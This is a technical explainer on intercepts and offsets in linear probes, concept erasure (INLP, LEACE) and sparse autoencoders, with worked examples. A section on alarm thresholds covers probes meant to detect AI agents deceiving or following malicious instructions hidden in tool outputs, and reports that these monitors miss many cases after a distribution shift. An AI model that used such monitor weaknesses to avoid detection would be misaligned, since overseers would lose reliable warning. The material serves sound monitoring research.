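# Intercepts and bias terms in affine probes, concept erasure and sparse autoencoders

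## Activations with a non-zero mean, and the difference between linear and affine maps

Intercepts and bias terms are constants that researchers add to, or subtract from, a neural network's internal vectors when they read or edit those vectors. They come up throughout interpretability, the study of what a trained network's internal numbers represent, and papers usually give them one line. Researchers need them because the vectors in most networks cluster around a point some way from zero. Ignoring this offset can cause serious problems or none, depending on the tool.

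An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own activation at every layer, with 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 2,560 in Microsoft's Phi-2. Interpretability work on language models mostly uses the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The shared mean is the average activation over a dataset. It is common to all classes of a concept, so if the concept is toxicity, the activations of toxic and harmless sentences both include it.

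A probe is a simple classifier or regression fitted on activations to predict a concept. For a yes-or-no concept, it predicts yes when the score w·x + b is positive, where x is the activation, w is a vector of weights and b is a number called the intercept.

An eraser edits activations so that a chosen concept can no longer be predicted from them. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) study erasers that replace each activation x with Px + b, where P is a square matrix and b is a constant vector.

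A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. These entries are called latents or, in many papers, features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses a form that subtracts a bias vector from the activation, determines which latents are active, combines their dictionary entries and adds the same bias vector back.

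### Why the average activation is not zero

Researchers first found the shift in word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. In 2018 Mu and Viswanath got better results from these vectors by first subtracting their mean. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. They write an activation from a dataset that exhibits some behaviour as αf + b + v, where α is the amount of the behaviour's direction f, b is a vector present in all of the model's activations, and v is a remainder specific to the example. Averaging over many examples cancels out v but not b, so the mean activation over a few thousand fantasy stories contains both the fantasy direction and the model's usual activation.

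*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) gives a measure of how large the constant part is. Adler, Byers and Crovella averaged the activations of each of 1,000 frequent tokens over a large sample of web text, which gives one point per token. They then compared the distance of this cloud of points from zero with the cloud's radius.

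| Model and layer | Distance of the centre from zero | Average distance of a token from the centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2, layer 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2, layer 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2, layer 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 |

The cloud is much wider than its distance from zero only at the very start of Gemma-2 (Google's open model). These figures somewhat overstate the mean's relative size, because averaging per token hides the variation between different uses of the same word. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, compared the mean with whole activations instead. In Phi-2, the average length of an activation grows from 25.9 at layer 2 to 131.9 at layer 28, while the length of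 the mean grows from 8.7 to 51.1. The mean stays between 33% and 44% of the typical activation length throughout. That share is substantial, but far smaller than in the most extreme networks, where the mean is much larger than the rest of the activation.

In those extreme cases the shift comes from a few coordinates that hold large, nearly constant values on every input. Simon and colleagues found such coordinates in the protein models ESM3 and AlphaFold3, where they cause dead latents in sparse autoencoders. They illustrate the pattern with one coordinate that stays near 1,000 on every input while the others vary around zero by about 1. Milder versions are common in language models. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes outliers in GPT-2 Medium that occupy the same coordinates at all token positions, whatever the text. In the last layer of eight models, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues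 (*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, 2025) counted the coordinates whose median value ranks among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. The counts ranged from 4 (OPT-13B) to 38 (Qwen-14B), out of several thousand coordinates.

Massive activations, which are single enormous values at very few tokens, are different from outlier coordinates. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) identified 10 outlier coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and massive activations occurred in none of them. A few massive activations can still shift the mean, so it matters which tokens are included. Tuomi, for instance, leaves out the first sixteen positions of each document.

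The origin of the shift is only partly clear. In Phi-2, Tuomi found no single source. Nearly every layer adds a small constant vector in roughly the same direction, and these add up. The network's bias parameters supply 41–47% of the result. Training alone doesn't explain the shift, because in a copy of Phi-2 with random weights the mean makes up an even larger share of the activation. Token embeddings, the vectors in a model's vocabulary table, also have a common shift, and *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites work from 2025 that traces it to Adam, the standard training algorithm. That doesn't seem to explain the shift in activations, at least in Phi-2, where the average embedding has a length of 0.42 and is almost perpendicular to the mean activation deep in the network.

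A network's predictions can depend heavily on the mean of its activations. When Tuomi removed the component of Phi-2's activations along the mean direction at layer 6, the model's next-token predictions changed by 1.43 in KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions). Removing the same amount along a random direction changed them by 0.02. Macocco and colleagues set 36 outlier coordinates in Pythia-12B to zero, and its accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 43.0% to 34.3%. A tool can therefore subtract the mean in its own calculations, but it generally has to add the mean back before returning an edited activation to the network.

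### Why LayerNorm leaves the mean in place

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, normalise activations before a layer reads them. The classic method, LayerNorm, subtracts a mean from each activation vector, but this is the average of that vector's own entries, so the mean activation across inputs can still be non-zero.

LayerNorm works on one activation at a time. It subtracts the average of the activation's coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. It then rescales each coordinate and adds a learned constant. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, contrast this with batch normalisation, which averages each coordinate over many examples. The shared mean is an average over examples, not the average over coordinates that LayerNorm subtracts.

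For example, the activations (8, 1, 0) and (8, 0, 1) each have coordinates that average 3. Subtracting that average gives (5, −2, −3) and (5, −3, −2), and dividing by the standard deviation, about 3.56, gives roughly (1.40, −0.56, −0.84) and (1.40, −0.84, −0.56). Each vector's coordinates now sum to zero, but the first coordinate is still the same in both vectors. The average of the two vectors is (1.40, −0.70, −0.70), and its length, 1.72, is almost the same as the length of each vector, 1.73.

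Gupta and colleagues show that subtracting the coordinate average removes an activation's component along one fixed direction, the vector (1, 1, …, 1). They passed a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven language models and found that activations already have almost no component along this direction. The subtraction therefore removes almost nothing, and it does not remove the shared mean. Llama models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction.

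Direct measurement also shows that the mean survives LayerNorm. In Phi-2, it still has a length of 6.6 to 10.1 afterwards, according to Tuomi. The division cancels the mean's growth from layer to layer but does not remove the mean. LayerNorm's learned constant is the same for every activation, so it can add to the shared mean or, as in Meta's OPT models, counteract it.

The mean activation depends on the dataset as well as the network. Tuomi compared Phi-2's mean on prose with its mean on other inputs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Fresh prose gave 0.97–0.98 and computer code gave 0.76–0.84. A single repeated token gave 0.02–0.05, so its mean was nearly perpendicular to the mean on prose. An offset estimated on one kind of text may therefore fit another kind less well.

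### A four-point dataset

Real activations have too many coordinates to check by hand, but four points in the plane are enough to follow most of the algebra. Suppose a concept has two classes:

- class 1 has activations (11, 1) and (11, −1)
- class 0 has activations (9, 1) and (9, −1)

The first coordinate is large on every input and carries the concept. The second varies just as much but is unrelated to the concept. Class 1 has mean (11, 0) and class 0 has mean (9, 0), so the shared mean is (10, 0). Subtracting the class 0 mean from the class 1 mean gives the difference of means, (2, 0), which researchers often use as the direction of a concept.

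Centring means subtracting the shared mean from every point. Class 1 moves to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and class 0 to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The class means become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference is still (2, 0). In any dataset, subtracting the same vector c from every point leaves the difference between the class means unchanged, because c cancels: (μ₁ − c) − (μ₀ − c) = μ₁ − μ₀. Someone who wants only the direction between two classes therefore doesn't need to centre the data.

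A point's position along the concept direction, however, depends on where we measure from. Take the difference between the class means as the unit of length. Measured from zero, the mean of class 1 is at 5.5 and the mean of class 0 is at 4.5, which makes both classes appear to have a great deal of the concept. Measured from the shared mean, they are at +0.5 and −0.5.

### Linear maps, affine maps and reference points

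A linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix, f(x) = Px, so it always sends zero to zero. An affine map also adds a constant, f(x) = Px + b, so it sends zero to b. The constant b is the offset, also called an intercept or bias term.

For any two points, f(x) − f(y) = P(x − y), so the offset b does not affect the differences between outputs. It shifts every output by the same amount and so moves their mean. If the inputs have mean μ, the outputs have mean Pμ + b.

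Affine maps are commonly called linear. Belrose and colleagues, for example, call b + Wx a linear predictor, though strictly it is affine. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) points out the same ambiguity in work on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Some of that work uses "linear" for functions with no constant term, and some uses it for functions that may have one.

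A map that halves the spread of the four points shows what the constant does. The linear version multiplies everything by ½, which sends (11, 1) to (5.5, 0.5) and the shared mean to (5, 0), and moves every point about 5 units. The affine version multiplies by ½ and then adds (5, 0). This sends (11, 1) to (10.5, 0.5), keeps the shared mean at (10, 0), and moves every point only about 0.7 units. Both sets of outputs have the same shape, with a difference of means of (1, 0), but the linear version also moves the whole dataset halfway to zero.

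The affine version amounts to subtracting (10, 0), halving, and adding (10, 0) back. Any affine map has a form like this. For every choice of reference point c,

Px + b = P(x − c) + d, where d = Pc + b.

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives Px − Pc + Pc + b, which is the left-hand side. Applying the map is therefore the same as subtracting a reference point c, applying the matrix, then adding the point to which the map sends c. If we want the map to send c to d, the offset must be b = d − Pc. If an edit should leave c where it is, then d = c and b = c − Pc. For halving around (10, 0), this gives b = (10, 0) − (5, 0) = (5, 0), as above. Not every affine map leaves a point fixed; a pure shift, x + b, moves every point. A probe outputs a number rather than a vector, and its natural reference point is one that should score exactly zero, on the border between yes and no.

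Choosing an offset means choosing a reference point. Leaving it out makes zero the reference point and keeps it fixed. Marshall and colleagues argue that steering methods which do this assume without justification that the zero vector represents the absence of a concept. Typical activations are often far from zero, and a network normally shows most behaviours to some degree.

The shared mean is the obvious alternative to zero as a reference point, but there are others. In the four-point dataset, the shared mean equals the midpoint between the two class means only because the classes are the same size. With three times as many examples of class 1, the shared mean moves to (10.5, 0) while the midpoint stays at (10, 0). A tool could also measure from the mean of one class, or from a centre that is less sensitive to extreme values. Probes, erasers and sparse autoencoders do different jobs, so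 the same reference point need not suit all three. The questions for each are which point to measure from and what goes wrong if that point is zero by default.

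## From regression to activation probes: how an intercept absorbs the shared mean

A probe scores an activation x as w·x + b, where the weights w set the orientation of the boundary between yes and no, and the intercept b sets its position. Fitting a probe is ordinary regression or classification with activations as the inputs, so statisticians knew how to choose b long before anyone probed a neural network.

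### The least-squares intercept

Take n activations x₁, …, xₙ with numerical targets y₁, …, yₙ, for example +1 for toxic sentences and −1 for harmless ones. Least squares chooses the w and b that minimise the sum of squared errors:

Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)²

For any fixed w, the derivative with respect to b is −2 Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b). It is zero when the errors average to zero, which gives

b = mean(y) − w·mean(x).

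With this b, each error becomes (yᵢ − mean(y)) − w·(xᵢ − mean(x)), which is the error of a regression without an intercept on centred inputs and targets. Fitting an intercept therefore gives the same w as centring the data first. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, state this equivalence for probes and then treat all their data as centred. The same algebra gives the best biases for a linear autoencoder.

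Centring the inputs is enough to get the same w without an intercept as with one. Centred inputs sum to zero, so adding a constant to all the targets doesn't change which w fits them best. It only shifts every prediction error by that constant. Centring the targets but not the inputs generally gives a different w.

Logistic regression, a very common way to fit a classification probe, behaves almost the same way. It fits a probability σ(w·x + b), where the logistic function σ turns the score w·x + b into a number between 0 and 1. If we add a vector c to every activation, changing b by −w·c restores every score, so the shared mean can't affect the best w. However, the best intercept for centred data is not always zero, so a classifier may still need one.

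### The intercept for two Gaussian classes

Two bell-shaped classes show why. Suppose the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ (which describes how widely the coordinates vary and how they correlate). A fraction π₁ of all examples belongs to class 1 and a fraction π₀ to class 0. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that an activation x belongs to class 1 are

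log(π₁/π₀) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀).

Both products contain the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which cancels because the classes share Σ. The rest has the form w·x + b, with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) and b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2 + log(π₁/π₀).

This classifier is linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to Ronald Fisher's work in 1936. The first term of b makes the midpoint between the class means score zero. The second term moves the decision boundary towards the rarer class, since an ambiguous activation is more likely to come from the more common one.

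For example, let the class means be (11, 0) and (9, 0), as in the four-point dataset, and let each coordinate have a variance of 1 within each class. Then w = (2, 0). If the classes are equally common, b = −20 and the border is at 10 on the first coordinate. If class 1 is three times as common, b rises by log 3 to about −18.90, and the border moves down to 9.45. The shared mean moves up to 10.5, so centring the data on it and dropping the intercept would put the border more than one within-class standard deviation from the right place. In this Gaussian setting, centring on the shared mean can replace the intercept only if the classes are balanced.

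### Four points that no probe can separate without an intercept

The four-point dataset has class 1 at (11, 1) and (11, −1), and class 0 at (9, 1) and (9, −1). With targets of +1 and −1, the probe w = (1, 0), b = −10 fits exactly, because class 1 scores 11 − 10 = 1 and class 0 scores 9 − 10 = −1.

Least squares without an intercept gives w = (4/404, 0), or about (0.0099, 0). Class 1 scores 0.109 and class 0 scores 0.089. All four scores are positive, so the probe predicts class 1 for all of them and is right 50% of the time. The weight is small because the fit divides the covariance between the first coordinate and the target, which is 1, by that coordinate's average square, which is 101. That average is the sum of the variance, 1, and the square of the mean, 100. Emneby and colleagues show that ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of w, divides the covariance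 by the variance plus λ/n. Leaving out the intercept here has the same effect on the concept direction as a ridge penalty with λ/n = 100.

A better fitting method would not help. A probe without an intercept that classified all four points correctly would need

- w·(11, 1) > 0 and w·(11, −1) > 0
- w·(9, 1) < 0 and w·(9, −1) < 0

Adding the first pair gives 22w₁ > 0 and adding the second gives 18w₁ < 0, which can't both be true. The same argument works whenever the two class means lie in the same direction from zero, because w·x then has the same sign at both means.

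The best possible accuracy without an intercept is 75%. The weights (1, −10) achieve this, with scores of 1 and 21 for class 1 and −1 and 19 for class 0. But this direction is 84 degrees from the concept direction and relies almost entirely on the coordinate unrelated to the concept.

A large shared mean does no harm if it is perpendicular to w. If we move the four points so that their mean is (0, 10) instead of (10, 0), the probe w = (1, 0) separates them with no intercept. The term w·mean(x) in the least-squares formula is then zero. The mean's effect on a probe therefore depends on its component along w, and knowing only its total length is of little use.

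### A constant coordinate as a substitute intercept

If we add a third coordinate that equals 10 for every point, a probe without an intercept can then separate the classes perfectly. The weights (1, 0, −1) give 11 − 10 = 1 for class 1 and 9 − 10 = −1 for class 0, and they are the only weights that fit the targets exactly. The third coordinate contains no information about the concept, but multiplying it by −1 gives the −10 that an intercept would have supplied.

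The accuracy is now perfect, but the learned direction, (1, 0, −1), is 45 degrees away from the concept direction, (1, 0, 0). Someone who compared the learned direction with other concept directions, or added it to activations to steer a model, would be using a vector whose component along the constant coordinate is as large in magnitude as its component along the concept.

The error in the direction depends on the size of the constant, whose weight must be −10 divided by its value. A constant of 1 needs a weight of −10, which tilts the direction by 84 degrees. (Appending a column of ones to the data is the textbook way to fit an intercept, and it is safe because users keep that weight separate from w.) A constant of 1,000, like the outlier coordinate that Simon and colleagues use as an illustration, needs a weight of only −0.01, which tilts the direction by 0.6 degrees. The lack of an intercept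 may therefore be quite hard to notice in networks with large outlier coordinates.

### Penalised intercepts

Researchers often have fewer examples than an activation has coordinates, so they usually add a penalty on large weights. The penalty should cover w but not b, because a large b only means that the shared mean is far from the border, which is no reason to distrust the probe. Emneby and colleagues define their ridge probes with no penalty on b. Some solvers do penalise it. The liblinear solver in the Python library scikit-learn, for instance, appends a constant feature to the data and penalises its weight along with the others.

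For the four points, a ridge penalty of λ = 1 on w alone gives w = (0.8, 0) and b = −8. The scores shrink to ±0.8, but the border stays at 10. If the penalty also covers b, the fit is w ≈ (0.047, 0) and b ≈ −0.376, which puts the border at 8. All four points are above it, so accuracy falls to 50%.

With n examples in the same pattern, the decision boundary lies at 10·n/(n + λ). For 10,000 examples and λ = 10, the boundary is at 9.99, so the error is harmless. For 20 examples and the same λ, it is at 6.67, well below both classes. The error therefore matters mainly for probes fitted on small datasets, or for networks whose mean activation is very large compared with the distance between classes.

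Penalising the intercept can also distort the direction, even when the penalty is tiny. On the four points with a third coordinate of 10, a penalty on w alone pushes the weight on that coordinate to zero, because the unpenalised intercept can supply the −10. If b is penalised equally, the fit gets most of the −10 from the third coordinate, where a weight has ten times the effect of an equal b. As λ approaches zero, the fit approaches w = (1, 0, −0.99) with b = −0.099. This direction is 44.7 degrees off, almost as far as with no intercept.

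Centring the activations first avoids both problems when the classes are balanced, because the intercept can then stay close to zero. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used a fairly strong penalty, λ = 10, on activations rescaled to zero mean and unit variance. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same settings and applies the same rescaling to new samples before scoring them. If training subtracts a mean m and deployment does not, every score is off by w·m.

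### Choosing a threshold for a difference-of-means probe

A difference-of-means probe takes w = μ₁ − μ₀ directly from the class means. It has no fitting step to produce an intercept, so users have to supply a threshold themselves. Answering yes when w·x exceeds a threshold t is the same as using the intercept b = −t.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used such probes, which they call mass-mean probes, to tell true statements from false ones in LLaMA-2 models. They compute the probability of truth as σ(w·x), with no offset. This works because they always centre their data. On the raw four-point dataset it would fail, because the direction (2, 0) gives scores of 22 and 18, and σ turns both into probabilities of almost exactly 1. They say in a footnote that they leave out the bias because they want directions. They also prove that a version of their probe that corrects for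 covariance matches logistic regression on Gaussian data, but the proof assumes class means at θ and −θ, so the midpoint is already zero.

Centring a new dataset on its own mean resets the threshold for that dataset without labels. The method requires roughly balanced classes, and a monitor that has to judge a single conversation can't use it because it has no dataset to average over.

Most later work sets the threshold explicitly. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, project both classes onto the probe direction and use the midpoint of the two average scores as the threshold. With 5,000 examples per class, their probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness reach 80% to 90% accuracy at the chosen layers of Gemma-2-2B. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also places zero at the midpoint and scales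 the axis so that the class means fall at +1 and −1.

The midpoint is the right border for balanced Gaussian classes that are equally spread out along w. If one class varies more than the other, the best border shifts away from the midpoint. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found that the equal-spread assumption fails for their probe, which checks whether a text complies with a written rule. They build the direction from as few as ten labelled pairs and choose the threshold on separate labelled data. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses separate data, but fits a small logistic regression to the scores to convert them into probabilities.

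Monitors that raise alarms need a different rule, because false alarms waste time and most activity is harmless. The usual method is to collect control examples without the behaviour and set the threshold so that only a small share of them, called the false-positive rate, exceeds it. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests probes for deception by AI agents, sets this rate to 1% or 2% of neutral turns.

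Low false-positive rates require a lot of control data. If we set the threshold at the highest score among m independent controls, the true false-positive rate exceeds α only when all m controls score below the level that a share α of controls exceeds, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses this formula to show that a 5% rate needs at least 59 controls for 95% confidence. By the same formula, a 1% rate needs 299. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) aims for 1% with only 40 to 47 controls per test, for probes that flag harmful instructions to robots. If those controls are independent, the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% is over 60%. The paper calls the resulting alarm rates indicative only. In one test the threshold was 0.0009, and the probe flagged 6 of 10 harmless controls for a new task.

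### What happens when the shared mean moves

Suppose we fit a probe on one dataset and use it on another in which every activation is shifted by a vector Δ. Every score shifts by w·Δ, so the right intercept for the new data is b − w·Δ, and the right w stays the same.

If all four points move by +2 along the first coordinate, class 1 is at 13 and class 0 is at 11. The old probe, with w = (1, 0) and b = −10, now gives them scores of 3 and 1. It assigns every point to class 1, so accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, even though w still separates the classes perfectly. Changing b to −12 restores 100% accuracy. Moving the points by +2 along the second coordinate would not have changed the scores, because that direction is perpendicular to w.

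This failure does not affect the most common measure of probe quality, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, counting ties as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Both scores in every comparison include b, so it cancels, and the four points have an AUROC of 1 before and after the move.

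This holds only if all the examples move together. If we pool the original four points with the shifted four and score them with one probe, the original class 1 and the shifted class 0 both score 1. AUROC falls to 0.875, although it is still 1 within each dataset. A difference in mean between datasets can therefore affect the pooled AUROC without changing the AUROC within each dataset.

### Experiments on threshold transfer

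Several experiments from 2026 measured how far off probe thresholds are on new data. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction and a threshold in each of 20 regulatory domains, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and tested every probe on the other 19, for 380 ordered pairs. Average AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, and no pair fell below 0.79. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It calibrated their thresholds on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and tested them on real users' prompts from ToxicChat. Gao tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. In that test, a false alarm means that at least one safe attempt, out of up to ten at the same task, exceeds the threshold.

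| Experiment | Threshold set on | Tested on | Intended false alarms | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadhu and colleagues | one regulatory domain | the other domains | 5% | median 7%; 26–31% at the 95th percentile |
| *Beyond AUROC*, detector MTK | Dolly prompts | ToxicChat prompts | 5% | 11.6–27.2% across four models |
| Gao | calibration tasks | test tasks | 10% | 18.7–20.0% |

The typical error in the first experiment is small, but a fixed threshold is risky because errors are large in the tail, and a user doesn't know in advance which domains will fall there. Accuracy at the midpoint threshold likewise drops from 90.3% to 88.0% on average, but to 55.6% in the tail, which is close to guessing.

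In the jailbreak experiment, the false-positive rate on new Dolly prompts stayed near 5%, so the calibration was sound. Dolly prompts receive lower scores than real users' prompts, which is consistent with a shift of w·Δ. A supervised probe and two other detectors also exceeded the target false-positive rate on ToxicChat in all four models. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, which both consist of real users' prompts.

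None of these experiments separates a pure shift of the mean from other changes, such as a wider spread of scores or a different share of positive examples. The share of positives affects the Gaussian intercept through its log(π₁/π₀) term. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) rules out a change in that share, because each test condition has one correct and one wrong answer per fact. The best cutoffs were still unstable when the same medical content moved from textbook language to patients' language, clinical notes or colloquial speech. At a fixed cutoff of 0.5, accuracy was 64–74% on textbook language and 54–68% on the others. For Gemma-2-2B, AUROC was slightly higher on patients' language than on textbook language (0.753 against 0.733).

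*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers of malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. The best threshold for the left-out dataset ranged from a probability of 0.01 to 0.73, which corresponds to a difference of about 5.6 in the intercept of a logistic model. Using 0.5 for every dataset instead lowered F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) by 17 percentage points on one dataset and by less than 1 point on two others.

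### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Refitting only a probe's threshold takes very little data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a video model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The paper kept the probes' directions fixed and tested them on new data. In seven of the twelve test settings, the model had seen enough in only 13–29% of cases. Accuracy with the old threshold in those seven settings was on average 23 percentage points below the best threshold's accuracy. Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 93% of that gap.

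Even the best possible threshold beat a constant answer of "not ready" by at most 2.8 points. Most of the recovered accuracy came from predicting "not ready" more often, because it was now the common answer. The probes still ranked cases better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.65–0.76, so they remained useful for choosing which cases to act on first. A new intercept can correct the position of the decision boundary, but it can't separate classes that overlap along w.

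The same limit applies to alarms. On real agent transcripts, the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has an AUROC of 0.979, but it catches only 56.8% of positive cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. The highest-scoring neutral turns score as high as most of the deceptive cases, so no choice of intercept would catch more of them at the same false-positive rate. Gao reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 positive cases at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms. In *Beyond AUROC*, recalibrating on real users' prompts brought false positives closer to 5%, but the detectors still missed most attacks of several types.

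When a probe does badly on new data, it helps to check AUROC and accuracy together. If AUROC is intact but accuracy has collapsed, refitting the intercept on a handful of labelled examples will probably fix it. If AUROC has fallen too, the direction may not transfer.

### Whether only the direction matters for interpretation

Many interpretability researchers fit a probe to find out how a network represents a concept, not to build a classifier, so they keep w and discard b. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fit probes with weights and a bias on an image classifier, then analyse only the direction of the weights. Marks and Tegmark take a similar view in their footnote.

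The view is right if the probe was fitted with an intercept or on centred activations, because w then does not depend on the shared mean, as the algebra above shows. A difference of means does not depend on it either, even without centring. The view is wrong for a regression fitted on raw activations without an intercept, where the direction can be off by 45 or even 84 degrees. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had particular reason to fit a bias, since their activations come from just after a function that sets negative values to zero, and so have a positive mean unless they are always zero. An auditor who uses a probe to check whether an eraser has removed a concept should fit an intercept for the same reason.

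Even researchers who want only the direction tend to need the offset at some point. In their main experiment, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collect a probe's false positives, which are images it wrongly classifies as containing a concept, such as a horse. The set of false positives depends on the probe's offset, b. The researchers then train a second probe to distinguish these images from other images without the concept. The second probe detects the real concept with 74% average accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes, which suggests that the ordinary probes rely heavily on correlated features.

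The offset also matters when interpreting raw scores. Palit and colleagues use a midpoint threshold to measure accuracy, but they leave it out of the score w·x when they trace which parts of the network produce a concept. Changes in this score don't depend on the offset, because it cancels. For example, the truthfulness score fell by 38.94 when they switched off one group of components, and it would have fallen by the same amount with any offset. But the percentage they report, a 93% drop, does depend on the offset. Measured from a midpoint of 20, say, the same change would be a 178% drop. The sign of w·x shows only which side of the origin an activation is on along w. They interpret a score of −21.44 for reasoning as evidence that the probe detects the absence of reasoning, but the midpoint between the classes could be even lower, which would put that score on the reasoning side.

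Fitting an intercept removes only one source of error in w. Emneby and colleagues centred their data correctly and still found that unpenalised least-squares probes pointed in directions the network hardly uses. In Llama-2-7B, they replaced one person's activation along the birth-year direction with another person's and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. With the unpenalised direction, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge penalty on w reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained specifically for such interventions.

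## Early concept erasure by projection without an offset

A probe only reads activations, whereas an eraser changes them, so a badly chosen reference point can do more damage in an eraser. The main erasers before LEACE were orthogonal projections. To project out a direction w, replace each activation x with

Px = x − w(w·x)/(w·w).

The result has no component along w, so a probe with weights w gives every projected activation the same score. The map has no offset, so it sends zero to zero and moves the shared mean from μ to Pμ. The four methods below use projections of this kind but choose w differently.

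### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The nullspace of w is the set of vectors with w·x = 0. The method has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project out the classifier's weight vector (or vectors, if the concept has more than two classes).
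3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

Ravfogel et al. tested INLP on GloVe vectors for male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words. A linear classifier separated male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly before INLP, and with 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. They used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT encodings of biographies. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

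The INLP paper writes the edit as Px and describes no centring step. One of its figures equates a classifier's decision boundary with its nullspace, which is correct only if the intercept is zero. The experiments used scikit-learn classifiers, which fit an intercept by default, but the projection uses only the weights. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, describe the intercept in INLP as "a single real value, which we may ignore".

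### Why INLP needs many rounds

On the four-point dataset INLP needs one round, because the classifier's weight vector, (1, 0), is parallel to the difference of means, (2, 0). Usually the two are not parallel. Suppose the coordinates are correlated within each class:

- class 1 has activations (12, 1) and (10, −1)
- class 0 has activations (10, 1) and (8, −1)

The class means are still (11, 0) and (9, 0), but the best classifier now has w = (1, −1) and b = −10, which gives scores of exactly +1 and −1. The classifier subtracts the second coordinate to cancel variation in the first that is unrelated to the concept.

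Projecting out (1, −1) sends class 1 to (6.5, 6.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and class 0 to (5.5, 5.5) and (3.5, 3.5). The class means still differ, and a classifier with an intercept gets three of the four points right. The second round of INLP has to project out (1, 1), which sends every point to zero and so erases everything else along with the concept. Projecting out the difference of means instead sends both classes to (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one step, and keeps the second coordinate.

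The intercept also affects when INLP stops. After the first round, all four points lie in the same direction from zero, so a classifier without an intercept gives them all the same sign and scores 50%. INLP with such classifiers would stop there, even though a classifier with an intercept could still predict the concept.

In the Gaussian case from the previous section, the best weights are w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). The factor Σ⁻¹ tilts w away from the difference of means and towards directions with little variance. Removing w takes away only the part of the difference that lies along w, and the next classifier uses what remains. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for least-squares regression. If X has one activation per row and y contains the targets, the best single direction to remove is Xᵀy, while INLP's first round removes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.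 On centred data with two classes, Xᵀy is parallel to the difference of means.

Each extra round removes more dimensions from the representation. *LEACE* reports an experiment on erasing 18 part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) from BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of 768 dimensions, 18 per round, but a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, the most that the differences between 18 class means can span.

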